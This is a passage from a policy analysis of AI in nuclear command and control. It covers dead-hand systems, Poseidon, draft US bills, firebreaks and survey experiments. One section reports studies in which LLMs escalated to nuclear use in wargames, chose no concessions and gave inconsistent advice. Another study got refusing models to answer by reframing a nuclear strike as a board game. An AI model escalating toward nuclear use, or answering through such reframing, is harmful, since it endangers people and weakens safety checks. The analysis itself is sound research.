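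The rule then has to define "target". If it means a set of coordinates loaded before release, an inspector can check them, but the rule forbids any nuclear weapon that searches for a mobile missile launcher. If it means an object, the weapon has to recognise that object on arrival and may choose the wrong vehicle. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), takes a middle position for weapons in general. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person has chosen the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla. Choosing a general type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify.

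### Perimeter and orders given in advance

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe how it reportedly works. Once someone activates the system, a network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack. If the sensors detect one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that the sensors measured radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure, and that the officer sat in a protected bunker. In most published accounts, the officer could then fire rockets that, in flight, broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

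The two accounts differ on what would trigger the handover of authority, which would matter to a drafter. In the first, the trigger is silence from the commanders. In the second, the system checks whether it still has a working communications link to the leadership. If the link worked but nobody replied, the system would hand over authority under the first account but not the second. Official Russian statements don't resolve this. Depp and Scharre cite only two, that the system was "combat ready" in 2011 and that it had been "improved" by 2018.

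Perimeter would usually be described as keeping a human in the loop because an officer must act before any missile is launched, but sensors and a timer determine which human has the authority to launch. The officer would be underground and out of contact with superiors, with no obvious way to find out whether Moscow had been destroyed or had only lost its communications. No one knows how likely an officer in that position would be to refuse.

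Now suppose a state removes the officer. A leader sets the conditions in advance, such as three nuclear explosions on national territory and an hour without contact, and the machine launches when both are met. Defenders could say that this is human control exercised early, because a person chose the conditions and targets and could have switched the system off. Leaders have also given human commanders launch authority in advance, as President Eisenhower did in the 1950s, and hardly anyone calls that a loss of human control.

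The comparison fails because a general can notice when the launch conditions have been met for the wrong reason. An accident at a weapons depot, for example, might meet them by setting off several warheads and cutting the region's communications. A general would have reasons to wait, such as the absence of incoming missiles, but the machine would fire. Pre-delegation to a machine shouldn't count as human control, because it removes people's control when they need it most, which is when the conditions have been met by mistake.

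A drafter who accepts this still has to decide how much to prohibit. A clause that forbids only the version without an officer would leave Perimeter legal, and Russia might sign it. A stricter clause could say that no system may transfer launch authority because of sensor readings or lost communications. That would cover the automatic part of Perimeter, but Russia would have to dismantle or redesign a system it has described as combat ready. Depp and Scharre want the United States to go further unilaterally and reject both dead-hand systems and any standing launch order that includes an algorithm. They think current American policy already appears to prohibit dead-hand systems.

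They also suggest a legal precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. The word "affirmative" is useful because it means that silence or a failure to object can't count as approval. "Appropriate level" is a weakness because a government could decide that the officer in the bunker qualifies, so a nuclear version should name the office that gives the order.

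### Poseidon and the long journey alone

Russia's Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and no crew. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run it on its reactor for the first time. Depp and Scharre write that it is reportedly meant for a second or third strike against the United States, though how Russia plans to use it is unclear.

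A torpedo of this kind would take 80 hours to travel 4,000 nautical miles at 50 knots (illustrative figures), while a land-based missile takes about half an hour. In 80 hours the two sides could agree a ceasefire, or the government that ordered the attack could fall. A rule that requires only a human launch order treats both weapons alike.

Depp and Scharre would ban nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms because they see an important difference between one-way and two-way vehicles. People who launch a missile have already decided to strike, but those who send out a drone that can return may only want to send a signal or move a weapon closer. They would have to order any strike later, over a radio link that may not work. The US military has lost drones before. Iran obtained a secret RQ-170 in 2011, and in 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after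 its operators lost contact. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said the new B-21, which will be able to fly without a crew, would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. This was a strong personal preference and has not become official policy.

The distinction doesn't settle how to treat Poseidon, which resembles a missile when fired straight at a harbour but a drone when sent to wait off a coast during a crisis, even if it can never return. Whether a vehicle is recoverable is therefore the wrong test, because one that waits for orders and then sinks would be allowed. A better clause would allow missiles but rule out patrols by forbidding any uncrewed vehicle from carrying a nuclear weapon out of its launcher until an authorised person has ordered a strike on a specific target.

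The clause still allows the 80-hour journey. A drafter could require a way to recall or disarm the weapon, but radio barely penetrates seawater, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that an uncrewed nuclear platform could be hacked. The requirement would also outlaw every intercontinental missile, since none can be recalled. A limit on travel time seems more practical. An American air-launched cruise missile flying 1,500 miles at 550 miles an hour needs less than three hours, so a six-hour limit would allow existing missiles but prohibit a torpedo that crosses an ocean. That would turn the clause into arms control for delivery vehicles, though, and a negotiator would have to offer Russia something in return. Inspectors would also have difficulty telling what a vehicle can do.

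A human launch order thus fixes Poseidon's target but doesn't ensure that anyone still wants the strike when the weapon arrives. The HALO Act's safeguard for lost communications wouldn't solve this, because it would only stop an uncrewed platform from engaging targets that no operator had selected. A torpedo that had lost contact could still carry on to the city its operators had chosen days earlier.

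### What the draft laws would catch

Members of both parties introduced the best-known American model for such a ban in 2023. AGORA's archived copy of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) bars federal spending "to use an autonomous weapons system" that is not under meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

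The second part of that definition is unusually good because a machine that determines when to fire fails it, even if a person picked the targets years before. But the definition applies only to an "autonomous weapons system", a term the bill takes from a Pentagon directive on weapons that can "select and engage targets" by themselves. A simple doomsday machine that fires at a fixed list of targets doesn't select any, so a lawyer could argue that the bill doesn't cover it. The bill forbids spending money to *use* such a system but doesn't mention building or testing one.

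The House version of the bill attracted five Republican and twenty Democratic co-sponsors, but the legislative tracker of the American Institute of Physics, AIP (2023), lists no action after the bill's introduction on 26 April 2023. Senators took up the idea again in June 2026, when the Armed Services Committee put a launch ban into its draft of the annual defence act, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The table compares these texts with two other Senate bills. Its last three columns interpret the wording, which no court has tested.

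| Text | Key words | A machine decides to fire | Software sends an order nobody gave | A weapon picks a new target in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | No funds "to use an autonomous weapons system" | Yes, if it also selects targets | Probably not | Unclear |
| U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, March 2026 | No AI "for the execution of launching or detonating" | Yes, if it also carries out the launch | Yes | Unclear |
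| HALO Act, June 2026 | No AI use that results in "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" | Yes | Yes | Partly, through its rule on lost communications |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act shows how easily deciding to launch gets confused with carrying out a launch. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) justifies the ban by arguing that the decision to launch should rest solely with the commander in chief, but the clause itself forbids AI in the execution of a launch. Read literally, the clause might outlaw a program that routes a genuine order around a damaged radio link, yet allow a president to launch on a chatbot's recommendation. The bill lets the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a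 time, but not its nuclear ban.

The committee draft has the opposite problem, since it covers the decision and leaves execution open. It also omits nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rival U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, covers targeting, and her office calls it an absolute prohibition on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. Yet the bill also lists those two uses among the applications that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. An approval procedure is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban, so a drafter should make clear which one prevails. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence act on 8 December, and anyone borrowing the launch clause should use that text instead of the June draft.

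Most of these bills also apply their ban to "artificial intelligence", a term that may not cover fixed-rule systems. Schwartz and Horowitz classify Perimeter as a fixed-rule system, so "any automated system" would be safer wording.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a model for an international text. Scientists, former politicians and campaign groups launched the appeal during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gave as one example a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems. "Delegating" is well chosen because it covers authority handed over in advance, which "deciding" may miss. Neither the appeal nor the French, British and American commitment defines "critical". The appeal also presented the principle as already accepted by China and the United States,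 which is a generous reading of the narrow Biden-Xi sentence.

### Locks and firebreaks

Engineers can build part of a red line into the equipment. The standard example is the permissive action link, the coded lock on most American nuclear weapons. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops worked close to them. Before that, the rule that only the president could release the weapons depended on guards and discipline. With the lock, a crew that wanted to break the rule would still lack the code. Later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

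The same lock would stop an AI agent, provided that the agent couldn't get the code. But the lock opens for any correct code, whoever or whatever enters it, so it wouldn't stop a computer that stores the codes and can send them. People can also undermine the lock. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes for unlocking its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. A rule that relies on locks therefore also needs a clause about the codes, for example that no networked computer may hold them and that two people must enter them by hand.

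A firebreak applies the same idea to the connection between an AI tool and the launch equipment. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. In *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network describes a project it runs with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of specific measures and try them out in tabletop exercises. The project's public description so far gives its aims and partners but no designs.

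A simple firebreak would run the AI tool on a network with no outgoing connection to the terminal that issues launch orders. An officer would read the tool's output on one screen and, if the president gives an order, type the order into a different machine. Testers can send a signal from the AI side and see whether anything reaches the terminal, so the firebreak is much easier to check than a promise about judgement. But retyping takes time, perhaps a minute, and a president facing a submarine attack may have only 13 minutes. Staff under that pressure will be tempted to install a shortcut. The firebreak also can't stop an officer from typing in an order based on a bad recommendation from the tool.

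### The case for automatic retaliation

Some American analysts want the kind of system that these clauses would prohibit. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in two articles that the United States needs its own dead hand (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that an enemy who expects to kill the president first may be tempted to try, a temptation that guaranteed retaliation would remove.

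The Soviet Perimeter system offers a better argument for automating launch than speed does. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and Depp and Scharre accept that this was the theory behind the system. A dead hand that responds only to actual nuclear explosions also has a real advantage over launch on warning, because it is immune to the most common kind of false alarm, in which a satellite or computer reports missiles that don't exist.

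The United States can get most of this benefit more safely because it keeps missile submarines at sea that an enemy can't easily find. A president can wait out a doubtful warning knowing that the submarines will survive. Depp and Scharre therefore recommend strengthening the forces that can strike second. That advice is less helpful to a state with a few dozen missiles and no such submarines. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states that doubt their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to tolerate risky automation.

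An automatic system might also help a state that wants to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the problem that a threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer doesn't take that into account unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine could therefore make the threat more believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

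Three survey experiments tested this. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version Putin would give the order, while in the other Russian AI systems would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

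| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 members of the UK public | About 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 percent either way |
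| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported military action. The wording may have increased opposition by stating that a computer would make the final decision. The second study dropped that sentence, and its results were too uncertain to show an effect on willingness to defy Russia.

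The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure how likely a machine was to carry out the threat, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from one. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The nine-point gap also amounts to roughly ten people, all of whom had seen the two versions side by side.

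The experiments suggest that an automated threat could sway some decisions. They don't show that the advantage would survive a real crisis, in which a government would have to prove that the system was switched on and NATO might conclude that Putin was bluffing. A state gains this leverage only by telling its opponent about the system, perhaps months after building it in secret. The red line should therefore forbid threatening to activate an automatic launch system as well as activating one.

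### Would any government hand over a launch?

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that this discussion is misplaced because no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine. It says political leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. Proposing it would end political careers in a democracy. Authoritarian leaders are even more reluctant to share power, and China's rules reserve the launch order for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that delegation would also bring little benefit, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, and no one has data from a nuclear war to train a system on.

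Some of this is persuasive. Even the Soviet Union, which feared a surprise attack enough to build Perimeter, seems to have kept an officer as the last step before launch. But the argument about pride assumes that the leader is alive to decide. A dead hand system takes over only when the leader can't act, so it lets a proud leader keep control of events after death. The lack of training data doesn't rule out a system of fixed rules. And a military that wanted such a system would probably not publish a request for it.

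However, an authoritarian leader who fears a coup may see a general with launch authority as more dangerous than a computer. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime with this fear might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them.

The claim is probably right about the United States, Britain and France under present conditions. It is weakest for a small nuclear power that expects an enemy to strike its leadership first. Under a law North Korea passed in September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law doesn't specify whether an officer or a machine would launch the strike.

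## Limiting AI in warning, advice and targeting

Even if every nuclear-armed state fully obeyed a ban on AI deciding on or ordering a launch, a president could still start a nuclear war because of a software error. Suppose an officer wakes the president to report that software has detected 200 incoming missiles, rates the attack as almost certainly real and recommends the second of four strike options. The president picks that option and gives the code. Even if the missiles don't exist, nobody has broken the ban, because only people decided and gave orders.

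Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation with no people in between. The chain would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch, though the American advocates of a dead hand come close. Most of the AI tools under serious discussion would be used before the decision, so a ban on letting AI decide to launch wouldn't cover them.

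Software can push a leader towards a strike even if every line it produces is accurate. This can happen when a summary omits the reasons for doubt, or when a list of options puts the most restrained one last.

### Strategic warning

The case for AI is strongest in strategic warning. Launch detection and tracking are already partly automated, and AI could help staff process, check and present the results, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, lists further uses: vetting possible launches faster as the volume of sensor data grows, spotting launch preparations in satellite images, and telling different kinds of attack apart. Telling attacks apart could matter a great deal, because a president who knows that only one missile is coming has more reason to wait.

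Faster processing by AI could also give a president more time. In a submarine attack, software that cut the time needed for the first confidence report from four minutes to one would leave 12 minutes for the briefing and the decision, compared with nine today. AI couldn't make radar confirmation come much earlier, because a missile has to enter the radars' view first.

Governments fear missed attacks as well as false alarms. Saltini notes that a model may mistake a harmless signal for a missile or fail to detect a real one. Adjusting a detector to make fewer errors of one kind leads it to make more of the other. Suppose satellites pick up 1,000 harmless heat signals a year that resemble a launch (the figures are invented). On a cautious setting, a classifier wrongly reports one of them and misses 5 percent of real missiles. On a sensitive setting, it wrongly reports 20 and misses 1 percent.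 A rule that only capped false alarms would push a military towards the cautious setting, and a state that expects to lose its silos or its leaders in a first strike would probably refuse to sign it. Better software can reduce both errors at once, which is the main reason not to ban AI from warning altogether.

It is hard to know how much better the software would be, because test flights and space launches show only how a classifier handles one or a few missiles.

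Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same sensor data that a real attack would generate, so Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor readings would almost certainly have called the attack real. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see that it was false. An AI with access to other information, such as reports on what Soviet forces were doing that night, might have done better. But it would then be judging Soviet intentions, a task for which Lin considers AI poorly suited.

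The 1979 case also shows a danger in merging data. If one program combines the satellite and radar feeds into a single assessment for officers, a fault in that program can defeat the two-sensor safeguard even when both sensors are working. Saltini thinks AI is most useful where its task is narrow and a backup is built in. A drafter could turn that into a rule: "No software may issue a combined attack assessment unless the warning teams also receive each sensor's own report by a route that doesn't pass through that software." A program like NORAD's Pathfinder could stay in use, but officers couldn't rely on its output alone.

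Following the rule would take some extra time, because people would have to look at two or three reports instead of one. The rule should therefore also preserve the minutes that faster processing saves, for example by forbidding staff to ask the president for a decision earlier than they would have without the software.

A state could also make itself less vulnerable to bad warnings, whether or not they involve AI. Lin points out that a country that gives up its silo-based missiles no longer needs to launch them before they are destroyed, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. Lin doesn't take a position on whether the United States should give up its silos. But the point matters in a negotiation, because the same warning software is riskier in a state that plans to launch within minutes than in one that can wait.

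### Advice on how to respond

Once a warning arrives, staff have to compare options and guess how the enemy will react to each. Saltini reports that militaries see AI as particularly valuable for this work. A few officers can't work through a dozen options and the likely reactions in ten minutes, but an LLM could at least produce a draft analysis.

Nobody can check an AI's draft strike advice the way an engineer checks a predicted part failure against what happens to the part, because there is no record of nuclear exchanges to compare it with. Officers also can't trace how a large model reached its recommendation, and Saltini notes that more transparent models tend to perform worse. Some officers would trust the advice too much, a tendency known as automation bias, while others might ignore a correct warning.

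*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest rule. It would forbid AI systems to make nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight. It would also either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or constrain it tightly "with technical specificity", but the paper doesn't give the specifics. Its general test for which military AI needs special oversight is a useful start. The test covers systems that can't work without machine learning and that contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. This would include an LLM that drafts strike options but not a fixed formula that calculates flight times.

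"Advice" is hard to define, however. Consider three messages that a program might show a president:

- "Forty missiles are on course for Montana."
- "An attack of this size is probably aimed at the missile silos."
- "Option 3 has the best expected outcome."

Only the third message is plainly advice, but the second could have just as much effect on what the president does. A drafter could define advice as any output that ranks nuclear options, recommends one or predicts how an opponent would respond to one. This definition would leave out the second message, which belongs under the rules on warning. It would also leave out an intelligence summary that an analyst wrote with a chatbot a month earlier, so Shanahan's proposal for compulsory disclosure would still be needed.

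### LLMs in simulated crises

The evidence that AI advice could be dangerous comes largely from simulations. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had LLMs run invented countries in wargames. As Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most of the models escalated, some began arms races and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. Saltini recounts that one model's explanation for its move towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world". Developers replaced those models long ago, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

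Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war.

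At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that the game's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne calls the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's scoring could explain this more simply. Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that concedes therefore usually loses territory. In a real crisis both sides can gain from backing down, but this game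 hardly allows for that.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rates. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne tied deadlines to particular scenarios, so the stakes may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying for advice under launch on warning, where there is always a deadline. A tool that recommended restraint in a test without a deadline might give very different advice when the president had nine minutes left.

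Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to pick a course of action from a fixed list. They varied which real country was making the decision, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

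The models' inconsistency matters more for a decision tool. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked the same question twice could be advised to threaten nuclear war one time and not the other. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a group of experts would have agreed more often.

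The models' answers also varied widely with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 percent when advising the United States. Part of this difference may be sensible, because states have different doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. But it means that testing a tool only on advice to its own government is weak evidence of how well it predicts the other side.

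*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language used can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on a single final move against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, with no possibility of retaliation. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese (30 runs in each language). Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the 40 percent to 93 percent. Five other models chose to launch in most runs in every language.

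Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This suggests that a developer's safety training is not a reliable safeguard, since an officer who describes a real crisis as an exercise might get an answer that the model would otherwise have refused to give.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behaviour varied enormously:

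| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a short scenario | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Play a long game that rewards escalation | At least once in 64 percent of games |
| Touchent | Make one move, with launch as the guaranteed win | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Still, the setting seems to matter at least as much as the model, so it is hard to treat a model's "tendency" to recommend nuclear use as a fixed property.

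A military tool would have its own instructions, documents and connections to other software, and Jensen and colleagues say that any such tool needs its own independent evaluation. The simulations can't predict how often such a tool would recommend a strike, but they can show which failures to look for. Testers should therefore repeat each question, add a deadline, swap the countries and use every language that the operators use. None of the studies measured whether a human leader would follow the model's advice, which is what people writing a rule on advice most need to know.

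This evidence seems to justify a ban on LLMs that rank or recommend nuclear options. Their answers are unstable and nobody can check whether they are right, and a president without these tools still has the black book and human advisers.

### Planning and changing nuclear targets

Target planning in peacetime is a better use for AI, because planners and lawyers have weeks to find any mistake the software makes before the option enters the black book. Lin's example is a program that works out the best flight path for a cruise missile. Saltini also sees a use for a model's tendency to make things up, because a strange scenario can be good practice in a wargame.

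In a crisis, there are only minutes to prepare and review a large new strike plan. Software might produce the plan in two minutes, but the legal review would take as long as before. The review would then be the slowest step, and there would be intense pressure to skip it.

Lin draws a similar line, treating preplanned target selection as less risky than real-time selection because people have time to examine the result. A clause could require a named planner and a named lawyer to each approve any target proposed by software before it enters an option for the president. This would in effect rule out large new strike plans written by AI during a half-hour attack, but allow them in a crisis that lasts two weeks.

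Planners would object that targets move. If a missile launcher has driven ten miles since the last review and the rule freezes the target list, a warhead could hit an empty field or a nearby village. The clause could let software update the position of a target that people have already approved, but not add new ones. That exception depends on the software recognising the same launcher again, so it brings back the problem of defining a "target" for weapons in flight.

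### Four proposals for where to draw the line

Simmons-Edler and colleagues sort AI by what it does, and would restrict its use in launch decisions and advice. In a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini instead sorted it by type of model, and called on the five nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3. The moratorium would last until states had developed and agreed on a full framework for assessing the risks. For less risky models, governments would discuss keeping human control while experts discussed the technical means of doing so.

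Lin's approach is a set of five principles:

1. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control, and "meaningful human control" describes their role better than "in the loop".
2. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a state's nuclear posture.
3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in nuclear forces, because they couldn't verify them.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
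5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by flagging warning signs about people who have access to the weapons.

Under the fourth principle, Lin gives six signs that a use of AI is less risky: the stakes are low, companies are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against a clear right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and there is an independent way to limit the damage if the AI fails.

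Su and colleagues propose two tiers. In the first, every nuclear-armed state would commit to human control over nuclear decisions. In the second, those states would identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for each. They base this on a similar proposal for autonomous weapons, which would ban some weapons completely and limit all the others, but their first tier is a general commitment to human control rather than a ban.

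The table applies the four proposals to three tools. The entries are interpretations, since none of the proposals addresses the tools individually.

| Proposal | Classifier for missile warning | LLM that ranks strike options | Learned program that plans flight paths in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Unclear | Banned or tightly limited | Unclear |
| Saltini | Probably halted | Probably halted | Depends on the type of model |
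| Lin | Doubtful | High risk | Lower risk |
| Su and colleagues | Depends on the systems states name | Depends on the systems states name | Depends on the systems states name |

Saltini's halt has a practical advantage, because an engineer can usually tell whether a program uses deep learning, whereas officials could argue for years over whether it gives advice. Saltini's 2025 paper describes current deep-learning systems, including LLMs, as unfit for the nuclear domain, which suggests that they would count as high-risk. But a line based on model type would treat a narrow image classifier and a chatbot much alike. Su and colleagues also warn that limits defined by a model's technical characteristics could soon become outdated. And a halt that ends only when rival states agree on a risk framework might never end, or one of them might lose patience and abandon it.

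Lin's tests fit the differences between uses much better, but Lin suggests judging a use by how many tests it passes, which could go badly wrong. An LLM adviser passes two tests, because it resembles commercial products and staff could carry on without it if it failed, but it does not pass the tests that matter most. A state that adopted the list should require enough time for review and a way to check the answer whenever the stakes are high, however many other tests a tool passes.

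Su and colleagues offer the most useful structure for an international text, mainly because the second tier can hold different rules for different functions, so a rule for radar software doesn't have to fit a chatbot. But most nuclear-armed states already accept something like the first tier, and the second is still empty. A drafter would do better to put the launch ban in the first tier and start the second with a few specific rules, such as separate routes for satellite and radar reports and a ban on using LLMs to rank nuclear options.

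### AI that threatens an opponent's nuclear forces

All these rules concern what a state does with its own nuclear system. AI used outside that system can also raise the risk of nuclear war, by helping a state find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons. Strategists call attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems counterforce.

Missile submarines are the clearest case. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might make them much easier to find. Su and colleagues describe a similar danger on land, where AI could track mobile missile launchers and guide conventional long-range weapons to them. The attacker would hope to limit the damage from a war, or to win it without using nuclear weapons. The defender would have reason to fire before losing its missiles, or to give local commanders authority to launch. It might do either even if the tracking software worked badly, because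 it could not tell that it did.

Attacks on satellites could also lead to the same result. Lin imagines an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the state that loses them could conclude that its nuclear forces are under threat.

Cyber operations could have a similar effect. Saltini expects that a state facing a rival with a much better AI warning system might look for ways to disrupt or deceive that system. Someone who tampers with the data to hide a real missile could accidentally make the system report one that doesn't exist. Su and colleagues suggest a norm against poisoning safety-critical data streams. This is one of the more promising ideas in the field, since no government benefits when its enemy wrongly believes it is under attack. But intelligence agencies want access to the same networks,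 and a state that finds an intruder in its warning system can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to read the data or change it.

Proposals for the weapons and sensors themselves are less developed. Su and colleagues propose that states coordinate their national rules for AI in missile defence and in underwater and space surveillance, but don't say what the rules should forbid. Lin doubts that any agreement would work, because every state would have to give up useful capabilities without being able to check that the others had done so.

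Targeting is the hardest function to limit because the same software serves both conventional and nuclear strikes. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and other operations, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Both accounts can be true, but the difference matters less for targeting, because a program that finds truck-mounted missile launchers in a conventional war can also find nuclear ones, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

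A military can also repurpose the software quickly. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the Chinese military adapted a publicly available LLM from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis and decision support. A ban on training models with pictures of nuclear launchers would have the same weakness, because a military could add the pictures to the training data in a crisis.

A state could instead restrict the strike itself by requiring its head of government to approve any conventional or cyber attack on a missile submarine, a nuclear-capable launcher or a warning satellite, whatever software found the target. This rule specifies who must approve which attacks, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. But it only works if commanders know what they are about to hit. Forces hunting a submarine may not be able to tell whether it carries nuclear missiles, and software that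 identifies it only as a submarine won't help.

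## Turning "human control" into criteria that can be tested

A president who sees only one recommendation and has 90 seconds to respond can satisfy a rule requiring presidential approval of a strike without properly weighing the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. To write such safeguards, drafters need requirements that testers can check in an exercise and mark as passed or failed.

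### What the debate on autonomous weapons offers

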